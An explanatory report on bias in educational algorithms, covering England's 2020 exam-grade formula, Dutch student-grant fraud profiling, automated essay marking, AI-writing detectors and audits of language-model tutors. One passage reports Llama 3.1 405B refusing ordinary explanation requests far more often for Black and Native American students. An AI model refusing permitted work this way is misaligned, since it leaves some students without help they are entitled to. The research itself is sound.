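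A school with four Latin students a year has too short a record to predict anyone's grade. So when a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both current and past entries, the formula gave more weight to the teachers' grades. Those grades were generous on average, so students in small classes tended to do better than equally able students in large ones. The adjustment was statistically reasonable, but it gave an advantage to schools that could afford very small classes, whether or not anyone intended it. Baker and Hawn report that small independent schools were among those that benefited.

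Before choosing the formula, Ofqual tested several alternatives on past data, partly to avoid one that systematically affected students with particular protected characteristics. It then compared the calculated grades across demographic and socio-economic groups and reported "no evidence that this year's process of awarding grades has introduced bias".

That finding and the public's sense of unfairness can both be right. Whether the process *introduced* bias is a narrower question than whether the grades were fair, because, as Madaio and colleagues argue, the formula passed on old disadvantages. Group averages also can't reveal an injustice to the best student in a weak school if such students are spread across every group. Ofqual's report covers results by type of school, which isn't a demographic characteristic, in a separate chapter from the equality analysis.

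Ofqual also used a loose measure of accuracy. In tests on 2019 results, its predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. By this measure, a B for a student who deserved an A counts as a success, but the student can lose a university place because of that one grade.

Ofqual abandoned the formula on 17 August 2020, according to a notice on its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), and went back to the teachers' grades. Students kept the calculated grade if it was higher, according to FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). This removed much of small classes' advantage, since everyone now got at least the teacher's grade. But students with generous teachers again did better than students with strict ones, which the formula was meant to prevent.

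### Fraud checks on Dutch students

Dutch students who live away from their parents have been able to claim a larger grant, worth about €200 a month more according to DutchNews.nl (2024). To find people who claimed it while living at home, the student-finance agency DUO gave every recipient a risk score from 2012 to 2023. A simple set of rules based the score on three factors, giving more points to vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents' address. Staff then went down the list, looked into individual students and decided who should get a home visit.

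In 2023, journalists asked lawyers about the students they were defending against DUO. Of 376 clients, 367 had a migration background, according to the first report by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that DUO hired to investigate. The education minister suspended the algorithm and commissioned a separate investigation from the accountants PwC.

Neither DUO nor its auditors had records of students' ethnicity. PwC used migration statistics for postcodes, which left its findings uncertain. Algorithm Audit got a better answer because DUO asked the national statistics office, which has records of where people and their parents were born, to count students by origin at each step of the process. The office returned figures for 1,401 groups of students, such as vocational students aged 19 or 20, or high-risk students whom staff had selected. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld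 figures for groups smaller than ten, so nobody outside the office learned any individual's background.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports the results for the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014, of whom 22% were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. These compare them with students of Dutch origin:

| Step | How many times as likely |
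|---|---|
| The formula rated the student high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
| The student got a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

The formula did not use ethnicity, but students with a non-European background were more often in vocational education and more often lived near their parents. Those two inputs acted as proxies for ethnicity and doubled these students' rate of high-risk ratings.

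Most of the disparity came from the manual step. Among students whom the formula had rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background, and among low-risk students 1.8 times as likely. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and points out that the work instructions could also have produced the disparity. For example, staff did not visit student houses and treated living with a relative as suspicious, although a student who lodges with an aunt is entitled to the grant.

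The ratio for fruitless visits, 3.0, is lower than the ratio for visits overall, which suggests that DUO found misuse more often when it visited students with a non-European background. This may mean that staff chose well whom to visit, but a case counted as misuse if DUO decided it was. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that a few conversations with neighbours could be enough for DUO to take away a grant, and that DUO lost a quarter of the cases students brought to court. DUO also drew random samples of students to check in 2014 and 2017, but they were too small to show whether misuse differed by background.

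#### Looking for bias without any ethnicity data

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, re-examined the 2014 data to see what an auditor could have found without help from the statistics office. Their tool starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which high-risk ratings vary most. It stops when another split would make the clusters too small. It then checks the differences on students it had set aside, because a program that searches for unequal groups will always find some by chance.

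The tool grouped 214,599 students into three clusters. In the worst-treated cluster, mostly vocational students living near their parents, the formula had rated 50% of students as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. Holstege and colleagues then returned to the official statistics and estimated that 41% of the first cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% of the others.

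This method is useful for deciding where to look, but it is weaker than it first appears. The tool grouped students by the same three inputs that determined their scores, so it was bound to show that vocational students living near home got high ones. The important fact, that many of these students had a migration background, came from the statistics office. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool can't establish discrimination by itself. They applied it only to the formula, so it could not detect the larger disparity in staff's choices.

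The Dutch government apologised in March 2024, before the official statistics were available, and later set aside €61 million for compensation. The minister called the new figures "lamentable". According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had no objective justification for its risk criteria. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that in 2026 a state commission on discrimination advised the government to stop this kind of profiling and check people at random or check everyone. DUO is still building a new detection system, and the current minister has promised an independent review before it starts.

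If the risk factors do predict misuse, random checks would send more visits to honest students. But they would spread the visits evenly and, with a large enough sample, finally show how common misuse is in each group.

### What outsiders could see that a laboratory test could not

Testing a model on old records shows only how well it predicts, and can overestimate even that. Early work on Wisconsin's system estimated an AUC of 0.86, but in use it was 0.80. To find out whether the warnings helped students, Perdomo and colleagues needed the labels that schools had received and the graduation records from years later, and only the department could supply both. They could not explain their uncertain result because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, nobody had tracked what schools did for the students they were warned about. The effect may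 have been small because the help was poor, or because many schools offered none.

Journalists had less access. For *DEWS and CCREWS district data*, the reporter Todd Feathers used Wisconsin's open records law to request the number of high, medium and low risk scores by race in every district from 2012 to 2021. Such totals can show how risk labels are distributed by race, but not whether the labels were correct.

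Gándara and colleagues measured a typical model's errors on a national sample, but with no system operator to ask, they could not determine whether those errors caused students at any college to miss tutoring or lose places.

In England, Ofqual did the testing itself and published the method, so outsiders could work out how the rule for small classes favoured some schools. They could not have seen this from Ofqual's accuracy figures for A levels, which excluded schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject.

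A laboratory test of DUO's formula could have revealed the doubled rate of high-risk ratings if the testers had data on students' origins. It would not have revealed the much larger gap in home visits, which depended on staff and their instructions. The students who were visited were best placed to notice that gap. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports that two lawyers and a student had told DUO of their suspicions, although the agency had claimed it never received such a warning.

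## How is automated marking of writing checked for bias?

The usual check is to have people and software mark the same essays, then see whether the software is harsher or more generous than the people towards some groups of students. This works only if the human marks are fair, so some researchers also use tests that depend less on those marks, such as giving the software the same answer written in two styles.

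### Comparing machine marks with human ones

The standardised mean difference shows whether software marks a group too high or too low:

standardised mean difference = (average machine mark − average human mark) / standard deviation of the human marks

If the human marks have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the software averages 0.3 points lower, the result is −0.25.

Quadratic weighted kappa measures how closely the individual marks agree. It squares each disagreement, so an essay that is two marks out counts four times as much as one that is one mark out:

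kappa = 1 − (total squared difference between the marks) / (total expected if the same marks were paired at random)

Suppose a person gives three essays 2, 3 and 4, and the software gives them 2, 3 and 3. The squared differences between the marks add up to 1. Pairing the marks at random would give a total of 3 on average, so kappa is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

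*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual thresholds for important exams as a kappa of at least 0.70 and a standardised mean difference of no more than 0.15. An auditor also needs these figures for each group, because software can meet these thresholds overall while marking a small group too low.

Group averages can mislead. In 2024 two ETS researchers, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang, had GPT-4o mark 13,121 essays by American pupils on a six-point scale. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o marked White, Black and Hispanic pupils about 0.9 points lower than human markers did, and Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower. Human markers gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave only three. Asian American pupils were the strongest writers in the sample, so a marker that rarely gives top marks would tend to lower their average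 the most.

Suppose software turns every 6 into a 5 and marks everything else correctly. A group in which 30% of essays are sixes loses 0.3 points on average, and a group in which 10% are sixes loses 0.1, even though equally good essays get the same mark in both groups. Auditors should therefore also compare students whose essays the human markers rated equally.

If the human markers are prejudiced, as teachers were in some of the experiments with names on essays, none of these comparisons will show that the software has copied them. Researchers can get evidence of this from another test. *Validity of automated essay scores for elementary-age English language learners* (2024) examined how well human and machine marks predicted the results of 2,829 pupils on two separate writing tests. If one set of marks underpredicts how English learners do on other tests, those marks are probably too harsh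 on them. The method is less useful if the other tests share the bias.

### Does the software favour some first languages?

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested an automated marker on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam that many universities require of foreign applicants. The essays included 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The marker was a version of Google's Gemma 3 that Gayed had trained on 480 other essays, and it scored essays from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

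The public data give human marks only as low, medium or high bands, so Gayed converted the model's scores into bands too. The model's band matched the human markers' band for 78% of essays, with a kappa of 0.702, just above the usual threshold.

Overall agreement was similar for every language, ranging from 76% to 80%. The results within each band were very different, as these four languages show:

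| First language | Essays people rated high | Agreement, all essays | Agreement, low band | Agreement, medium band | Agreement, high band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | 77% | 20% | 64% | 86% |
| Spanish | 42% | 78% | 44% | 84% | 75% |
| Korean | 23% | 79% | 74% | 89% | 58% |
| Japanese | 17% | 79% | 64% | 92% | 52% |

The model gave a medium mark to nearly half of the Japanese speakers' essays that people had rated high, but to only about a seventh of the German speakers'. The overall figure hides this because most Japanese speakers' essays were in the medium band, where a slightly low score usually leaves an essay in the same band. (The German figure for the low band rests on only 15 essays.)

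Kappa for each language would also have been misleading. It was lowest for German speakers, at 0.531, partly because few of their essays were in the low band. When marks are bunched together, randomly paired marks agree fairly well, which lowers kappa.

Gayed then compared the model's original scores within each band. Speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher on average than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, by 0.21 points among low-rated essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. Human raters also gave some groups higher marks, so much of any gap would reflect that difference if the essays were not split into bands.

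The mix of languages in the 480 training essays does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them, but the model marked Korean speakers relatively harshly and Spanish speakers relatively generously. Gayed sees two possible explanations. The model's marks may depend on features of East Asian writers' English that should not affect them. Or the bands may be so broad that European writers' essays really are better on average within each one.

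Gayed's figures give some support to the second explanation. The languages whose speakers got the most generous machine scores within bands are almost exactly those with the most essays in the high band. Hindi, which isn't in the European group, ranks third for generous scoring and second for high-band essays. Broad bands would produce this pattern, since a group with many excellent writers will probably have more essays near the top of the medium band. But the model could also be exaggerating real differences between the groups. Settling the question would take the exam's original half-point scores or a second round of human marking.

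An earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu, which Gayed discusses, found that a version of GPT-3.5 also marked German speakers too generously, by 0.29 standard deviations. That study used essays from the same collection, so the same doubt applies. By contrast, The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 study in which e-rater, ETS's older marking software, tended to give TOEFL writers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than people did. Some of these writers may have memorised well-structured paragraphs that human markers recognised as off-topic. Findings about one marking system therefore don't reliably apply to another.

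The French study by Wilkens and colleagues found almost no bias. They trained eight kinds of model on 27,683 essays from the Test de connaissance du français, a French-language exam taken for purposes such as citizenship or immigration to Canada. They checked whether the size or direction of the models' errors was related to the candidate's gender, the candidate's everyday language or the type of writing task. According to *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), such measures show how much of the difference between machine and human marks can be explained by demographic characteristics.

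Language features explained almost none of the variation in marking errors across all the essays. Some effects appeared among the 791 essays on which two human markers had disagreed by two levels out of six. For one model, everyday language explained 20% of the variation in the size of the errors in this group. Wilkens and colleagues call this effect small, which seems to understate it, but the figure comes from a small and unusually difficult set of essays. They found no bias in a separate set of 961 essays, each marked by between 9 and 55 people. Using that many markers averages out individual quirks, but not a prejudice that most of the markers share.

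The French models may really be fairer than Gayed's, since they were trained on far more essays, balanced across languages and levels. But a gap like Gayed's may also have been harder to detect in this study. When choosing the sample, Wilkens and colleagues put Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers into a broad "other" category. If they used the same categories to check for bias, they could have missed differences between European and East Asian writers.

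They also looked at individual essays that the software had badly misjudged. One candidate wrote "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag), and another typed "è" instead of "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem or an eye condition. Human markers placed such essays at an intermediate level, but the software placed them at the lowest. Comparing candidates by gender or language would not reveal unfairness to people with dyslexia or poor eyesight. The exam body uses its marking software alongside human markers, who can catch some of these cases.

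### When training data include few strong English learners

Software may under-mark good answers because it was trained on few like them. Wang, Wu and colleagues studied this in *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), using short answers that eighth-graders in California wrote to science questions. Human markers had scored the answers 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of theirs got the top score. Top-scoring answers by English learners therefore made up less than 1% of the data.

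As with Harbour's deaf students, errors on such a small group barely affect a model's training loss. The model may learn to link top scores with fluent speakers' phrasing as well as with correct science.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on about 1,400 answers to each of five questions. They measured how much it widened the gap in top scores:

amplification = gap in the machine's marks − gap in the human marks

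The gap here is the percentage of fluent speakers who get the top score minus the percentage of English learners who do. If human markers give the top score to 20% of fluent speakers and 4% of English learners, their gap is 16 percentage points. If the machine's gap is 17.2 points, the amplification is the difference, 1.2 points.

The model widened the gap between English learners and fluent speakers on all five questions, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. The effect was consistent but small, adding 3% to 9% to the gap in the human marks. The measure combines under-marking of English learners with over-marking of fluent speakers, so it doesn't show how many good answers lost marks.

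The researchers then tried to fill the hole in the data with synthetic answers. GPT-4o took the scientific content of a fluent speaker's top-scoring answer and rewrote it in the style of a real answer by an English learner. A second model discarded the results that did not look authentic. Wang and colleagues compared this with other ways of adding 20 answers per question:

| Answers added to the training data | Average amplification, in percentage points |
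|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Copies of existing top answers by English learners | 1.2 |
| Paraphrases of those answers | 1.3 |
| New real top answers by English learners | 0.9 |
| Synthetic answers | 0.7 |

Synthetic answers reduced the amplification on four questions and slightly increased it on the fifth. Overall accuracy barely changed. The results varied so much between training runs that the synthetic answers may be no better than real ones, but since real answers are scarce, synthetic ones would be useful even if they only worked about as well.

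The method assumes that a marker can separate what a student knows from how the student writes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be possible when the exam also tests language. In an English essay exam, giving top marks to answers with typical learner errors could teach the model the wrong standard.

### The same answer in a different style

In a counterfactual test, a system marks the same work twice, with changes only to what the work suggests about the student. The test doesn't require fair human marks, because it compares two machine marks.

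Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 20 questions in each of maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote every answer in three ways, adding grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. A maths answer might become "2x is becoming 8". They asked two LLMs, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, to mark the answers out of 10 and told them not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

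The models still marked the rewritten essays down:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Marks in maths and programming hardly changed. The only statistically significant drop was 0.4 points, when Qwen marked maths answers with non-native phrasing. With 12 comparisons across the two subjects, one significant result could easily be chance. The results probably differ from those for essays because a model can recognise a correct solution however the student words it, while an essay has no single right answer to check.

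This is good evidence that telling a model to ignore style does not reliably work, but the size of the penalty is less certain. The researchers wrote all the answers themselves, and 20 essays is a small sample. Putting a formal argument into slang can also make it vaguer, and no independent marker confirmed that the rewritten essays were as good as the originals. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may follow the instruction better. A school could cheaply repeat the test on its own students' essays with the model it plans to use, and teachers could check that each rewrite makes the same argument.

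### Software that claims to detect AI writing

Many colleges also run essays through software that estimates whether an AI wrote them. The main concern is the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written essays that the software flags as AI-written.

In 2023 researchers at Stanford tested seven AI text detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). The same detectors were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

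Many detectors measure how predictable the words in a text are, and people writing in a second language often use a narrower, more predictable vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports two experiments that support this explanation. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, more of them were falsely flagged as AI-written. Far fewer of the TOEFL essays were falsely flagged after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, so an honest student could have lowered the risk of an accusation by using AI.

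Those detectors are now old, and recent tests give a more mixed picture. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, ran four freely available detectors on thousands of essays by American school pupils. These are the shares of human-written essays that the detectors failed to recognise as human:

| Detector | English learners | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| Radar | 37% | 35% |
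| E5 | 80% | 76% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% |

All four tools did worse on English learners' essays, but only Desklib's gap was large compared with its overall error rate. The other three were too inaccurate to use on anyone. Pupils with disabilities also fared worse with Desklib (19% compared with 16%) and E5 (81% compared with 63%), but better with ZipPy.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 AI-text detectors on 104,752 documents written by non-native English speakers between 2018 and 2022, mostly academic papers and application essays. ChatGPT came out at the end of that period, so almost every flag was a mistake. Four detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the documents, three flagged between 17% and 25%, and six flagged at least 88%.

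The extreme results call for some caution. Park and colleagues used one cut-off for every detector, which probably made some look worse than they would with their own cut-offs. They also included no AI-written texts, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored perfectly. The study had no native speakers for comparison, so it can't show whether non-native writers fared worse.

A native-speaking editor also corrected a copy of each document. Editing cut one detector's false positive rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 20% to 27%. A student who pays for proofreading could therefore become more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector the college uses.

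Neither study tested the commercial detectors that colleges usually buy, and most of the figures for those detectors come from the companies that sell them. After the 2023 study, Turnitin reported that its detector treated native and non-native writers significantly differently only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Pangram, a competitor, puts Turnitin's false positive rate on longer texts at 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native speakers, and its own at 0.02% and zero. If these figures are right, the best commercial detectors have largely closed the gap that the Stanford researchers found, though independent tests on students' coursework would be more convincing.

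Even a low false-positive rate produces many false accusations. At a rate of 1.4%, a college that checks 20,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag 280 of them. A teacher can check a plagiarism report against the copied source, but an AI detector provides nothing comparable to verify. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions reports of detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI, though so far the evidence is anecdotal. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a commentary from a British higher-education think tank, warns that the students most likely to be wrongly accused are also the least able to cope with a misconduct case.

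A college can test a detector for bias before buying it. Essays that students submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are almost certainly human work, so the college can run them through the detector and compare the false positive rates by first language and disability. It should also test some AI-written essays, because a detector that flags almost nothing will also have a low false positive rate.

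## Do language-model tutors treat students differently according to who they seem to be?

Language-model tutors often treat students differently when the prompt states a student's race, income, language or disability. When the only clue is a name, the differences are usually smaller and less consistent. Researchers have found such differences in essay feedback, explanations and tutoring conversations, but none of the studies below measured whether real students learned less as a result.

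### How a counterfactual test works

A tutor's reply has no single right answer to compare it with, so researchers mostly use counterfactual tests, like the one that rewrote essays in a different style before marking. For a tutor, the steps are:

1. Choose a set of essays or problems and keep them fixed.
2. Write prompts that differ only in how they describe the student. One might include "The student is White", another "The student is Black", and a third no description at all.
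3. Have the model reply to every essay or problem under each prompt.
4. Compare the replies on something measurable, such as word choice, reading level or how often the tutor gives away the answer.
5. Check that the difference is larger than the model's ordinary variation. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce two different replies.

Since the students' work is identical, a consistent difference between the replies must come from the description of the student. The test does not show which reply would teach the student more.

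### Feedback on identical essays

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to comment, as an English teacher would, on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars that some people think aliens built. For each essay, they varied one sentence about the student.

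They then looked for words that were more common in one batch of feedback than in another, using the log-odds ratio:

log-odds ratio = ln(odds of the word in batch 1 / odds of the word in batch 2)

Suppose "great" appears 200 times in 10,000 words when the prompt describes the students as Black, and 100 times in 10,000 when it describes them as White. The odds are 200/9,800 and 100/9,900, so the odds ratio is about 2.02 and its logarithm is 0.70, where zero would mean the word was equally common in both. Dividing the logarithm by its standard error, roughly √(1/200 + 1/100) = 0.12, gives a z-score of 5.7, well above the 1.96 needed for significance. A rarer word that appeared four times in one set of responses and twice in the other would have almost the same ratio but a z-score of only 0.8.

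Tan and colleagues added a correction that makes estimates for rare words more stable. They kept only words that appeared at least 30 times and differed significantly in more than one model. These are some of the words they found:

| Description | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
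| Hispanic | White | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, claim, argument, reasoning |
| Female | Male | love, feel, empathy, appreciate | specific, explain, claim, data |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, love, interesting, great | nuanced, structure, grammatical, academic |
| English learner | No description | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, claim, reasoning |
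| Learning disability | No description | help, great, easier, simpler | analysis, argument, reasoning, vague |

Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. Earlier research found that human teachers also overpraise minority students and hold back criticism, sometimes for fear of seeming racist. Tan and colleagues also argue that Black students got feedback written as if their English were weak. Their word list doesn't support this well, because "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were less common in feedback to Black students than to White ones.

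One measure of the shift is the share of feedback made up of each group's 20 most distinctive words, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic. The words typical of feedback to Black students made up 1.0% of the total when the prompt gave no description, 2.9% when it described the student as Black and 1.4% when it described the student as White. The share rose from 4.9% to 8.7% for English learners, but only from 6.1% to 6.7% for girls.

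Some of this rise was guaranteed, because the researchers chose the words for being more common in the same feedback where they then counted them. Choosing the words from half the essays and counting them in the other half would give a fairer estimate. The word lists for race and gender also depended heavily on the assignment. The two essay topics shared only 24% to 38% of the top words, although many of the others were near-synonyms. For achievement, language, disability and motivation, the topics shared 63% to 72%.

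When Tan and colleagues replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same patterns appeared, but they were weaker and noisier.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, studied only gender. They used 600 other student essays and six models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller DeepSeek model based on Qwen. In one experiment, they kept the essay the same and described its author in the prompt as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school. In the other, they gave no information about the author in the prompt but swapped gendered words in the essay, such as "he" and "she".

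The researchers converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers, and measured the distances between embeddings. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. To see how much feedback varies by chance, they also submitted 300 unaltered essays a second time and found almost no difference between the two sets of feedback.

The description of the author changed the feedback in three of the six models. The effect was small for GPT-5 mini (0.20 standard deviations), medium for GPT-4o mini (0.62) and large for Llama 3 8B (1.19). Changing male words in the essay to female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, but changing female words to male ones had no clear effect in any.

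A distance between two replies doesn't show that either is worse. Feedback that begins with "Emily" will differ slightly from feedback that begins with "John", even if the advice is the same. Some word swaps also changed what the essay was about. One replaced the Seagoing Cowboys, a real post-war programme, with "Seagoing Cowgirls", which a good teacher might query. Reading the replies gives better evidence of bias. Du and colleagues found more feedback that left the choice to the student, along the lines of "you could explore", when the cues were male, and more directive feedback when they were female.

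### Simpler explanations for some students

An earlier study, *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, gave models two tasks. In the first, the model chose one of several ready-made explanations at different levels of difficulty. In the second, it wrote its own. The prompt described the student by a single characteristic, such as "low-income", and asked for an explanation suited to the student's experience and prior knowledge.

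The researchers measured the difficulty of the written explanations by averaging three reading-level formulas. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 8, so an American eighth-grader should be able to read it. With 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word it scores about 14, which is college level. The other two formulas also use the length of words and sentences.

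The study introduced two bias scores. Both start by standardising each group's average within a set of related groups, such as income levels:

Z = (group's average − average of all groups in the set) / standard deviation of the groups

Mean absolute bias = average of the Z values, ignoring their signs

Maximum difference bias = largest Z − smallest Z

Suppose explanations for low-, middle- and high-income students have average reading levels of grades 9, 11 and 13. The Z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the mean absolute bias is 0.82 and the maximum difference bias is 2.45. But averages of 10.9, 11 and 11.1 would produce the same bias scores. As the formula is written, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so readers also need to see the reading levels. The bias scores also don't show which group got the simpler explanations.

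The main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Mean absolute bias was highest for income, and maximum difference bias was highest for income and disability. Both scores were lowest for sex and race. In one example, GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student by describing friends who trade apples for oranges, but mentioned international business when explaining them to a high-income student.

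The direction of bias could depend on the task. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for students with disabilities than for other students, but wrote simpler explanations for them. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation more than 90% of the time for Black and Native American students and less than 20% of the time for every other group. If the refusals came from a safeguard against stereotyping, it led to unequal treatment.

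#### The India-United States audit

*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) used the same two tasks but combined several characteristics in each description. Gupta, Patil and colleagues wrote 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States. The Indian profiles covered caste, income, gender, disability, type of college, home location, school board and language of instruction. The American profiles replaced caste, school board and language of instruction with race and type of school. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B.

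Income affected the difficulty of explanations in all four models. These are average reading levels for GPT-4o mini's explanations of problems from India's engineering entrance exam:

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Gap in grade levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low income, India | 11.11 | 10.68 | 0.43 |
| High and low income, United States | 11.23 | 10.62 | 0.61 |
| Without and with a disability, United States | 11.33 | 10.57 | 0.76 |

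Combining characteristics widened the gaps. High-income students at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology got explanations 1.15 grade levels harder than low-income students at state colleges. The gap reached 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles, but this is the most extreme comparison, and extremes partly reflect chance when each combination has few explanations.

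Gupta and colleagues conclude that disadvantages compound, meaning that their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Disability lowered the reading level by 1.06 grades for students from Scheduled Tribes and by 0.54 for those from Scheduled Castes, two officially recognised disadvantaged groups. This difference could be partly chance, but it is better evidence of compounding than a wide gap between extreme profiles, which separate effects could produce by adding up. Caste and race by themselves made no significant difference in most comparisons, so an audit of only those two could have missed most of what the researchers found.

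Three of the four models gave simpler explanations to students taught in Hindi or a regional language than to those taught in English. On a set of maths problems, English-medium profiles received all of the most complex tenth of explanations. Within the IITs, Gupta and colleagues report a gap of about 2.6 grade levels. They call medium of instruction the largest single effect in India, but its average effect was only 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations, while income effects reached 0.81. The widest language gaps therefore probably apply to particular profiles, not to Hindi-medium students in general.

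#### What a reading level leaves out

Gupta and colleagues print two of Qwen's explanations of the same problem, about a lamp and a capacitor connected to an alternating-current supply. The explanation for a high-income student at an IIT scored 18.7, and the one for a disabled, low-income student at a state college scored 8.4. Both wrongly subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor. Voltages in such a circuit don't add up that way, and the correct figure is about 173 volts. The scores come from a formula based on the length of words and sentences, which can't detect this error.

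It also can't distinguish a clear explanation from one that lacks content. The simpler reply explains what a phase angle is, which many students would find helpful, but it reached the length limit before giving the answer. The more complex reply did give the answer. If a real tutor had the same limit, the student who received the simpler reply would get less content as well as simpler wording. Finding out whether students given simpler explanations are taught less requires checking which ideas and steps each explanation includes. Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which reading level is best for learning.

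### Whole tutoring conversations

Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) measured teaching more directly in *EduFair-Bench*. They had five models tutor a simulated student through maths, physics and chemistry problems, for up to ten turns each. The student was always Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to struggle, make mistakes and often ask for the answer. In the main experiment, only the tutor's prompt described the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income.

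A second language model then judged every turn by the tutor on five questions:

- Did the tutor recognise the student's mistake?
- Did it avoid giving away the answer?
- Did it break the problem into smaller steps for the student to attempt?
- Did it leave the student with something specific to do next?
- Did it correct the student tactfully?

On a sample of 180 turns, the judge's agreement with three human researchers ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 (perfect agreement) across the five measures.

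Zhao and colleagues compared scores on the same problem under two descriptions, so that a hard problem would not count against either group. The rank-biserial correlation, r, summarises these paired differences. Suppose a tutor's scores for a native-born student minus its scores for an immigrant are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 on four problems. Ranked by size from smallest to largest, the positive differences have ranks 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 8, and the negative one has rank 2:

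r = (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6

Zero means that neither group does better overall. Zhao and colleagues treat anything of at least 0.10 in either direction as meaningful. Each tutor has 12 results, one for each of the four characteristics in each of the three subjects, averaged over the five measures with the signs ignored:

| Tutor | Average gap | Results of 0.10 or more, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.067 | 1 |
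| TutorRL 7B | 0.095 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.113 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.115 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.115 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model's fairness is largely unrelated to its capability. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results give schools good reason not to assume that a more capable tutor will be fairer. The largest gaps were in physics and related to students' first language and immigration.

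TutorRL is a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that its developers trained further by rewarding good teaching. Zhao and colleagues found that this training narrowed some gaps between groups of students and widened others. Gaps by first language grew in all three subjects, for example from 0.069 to 0.144 in maths, while gaps by immigration background and family income shrank in all three. In physics, the difference in tact fell from 0.294 to 0.163, but the difference in recognising mistakes rose from 0.150 to 0.212. The average gap fell slightly, so the training may have helped a little overall, but the developers would have had to test the model to know which groups benefited.

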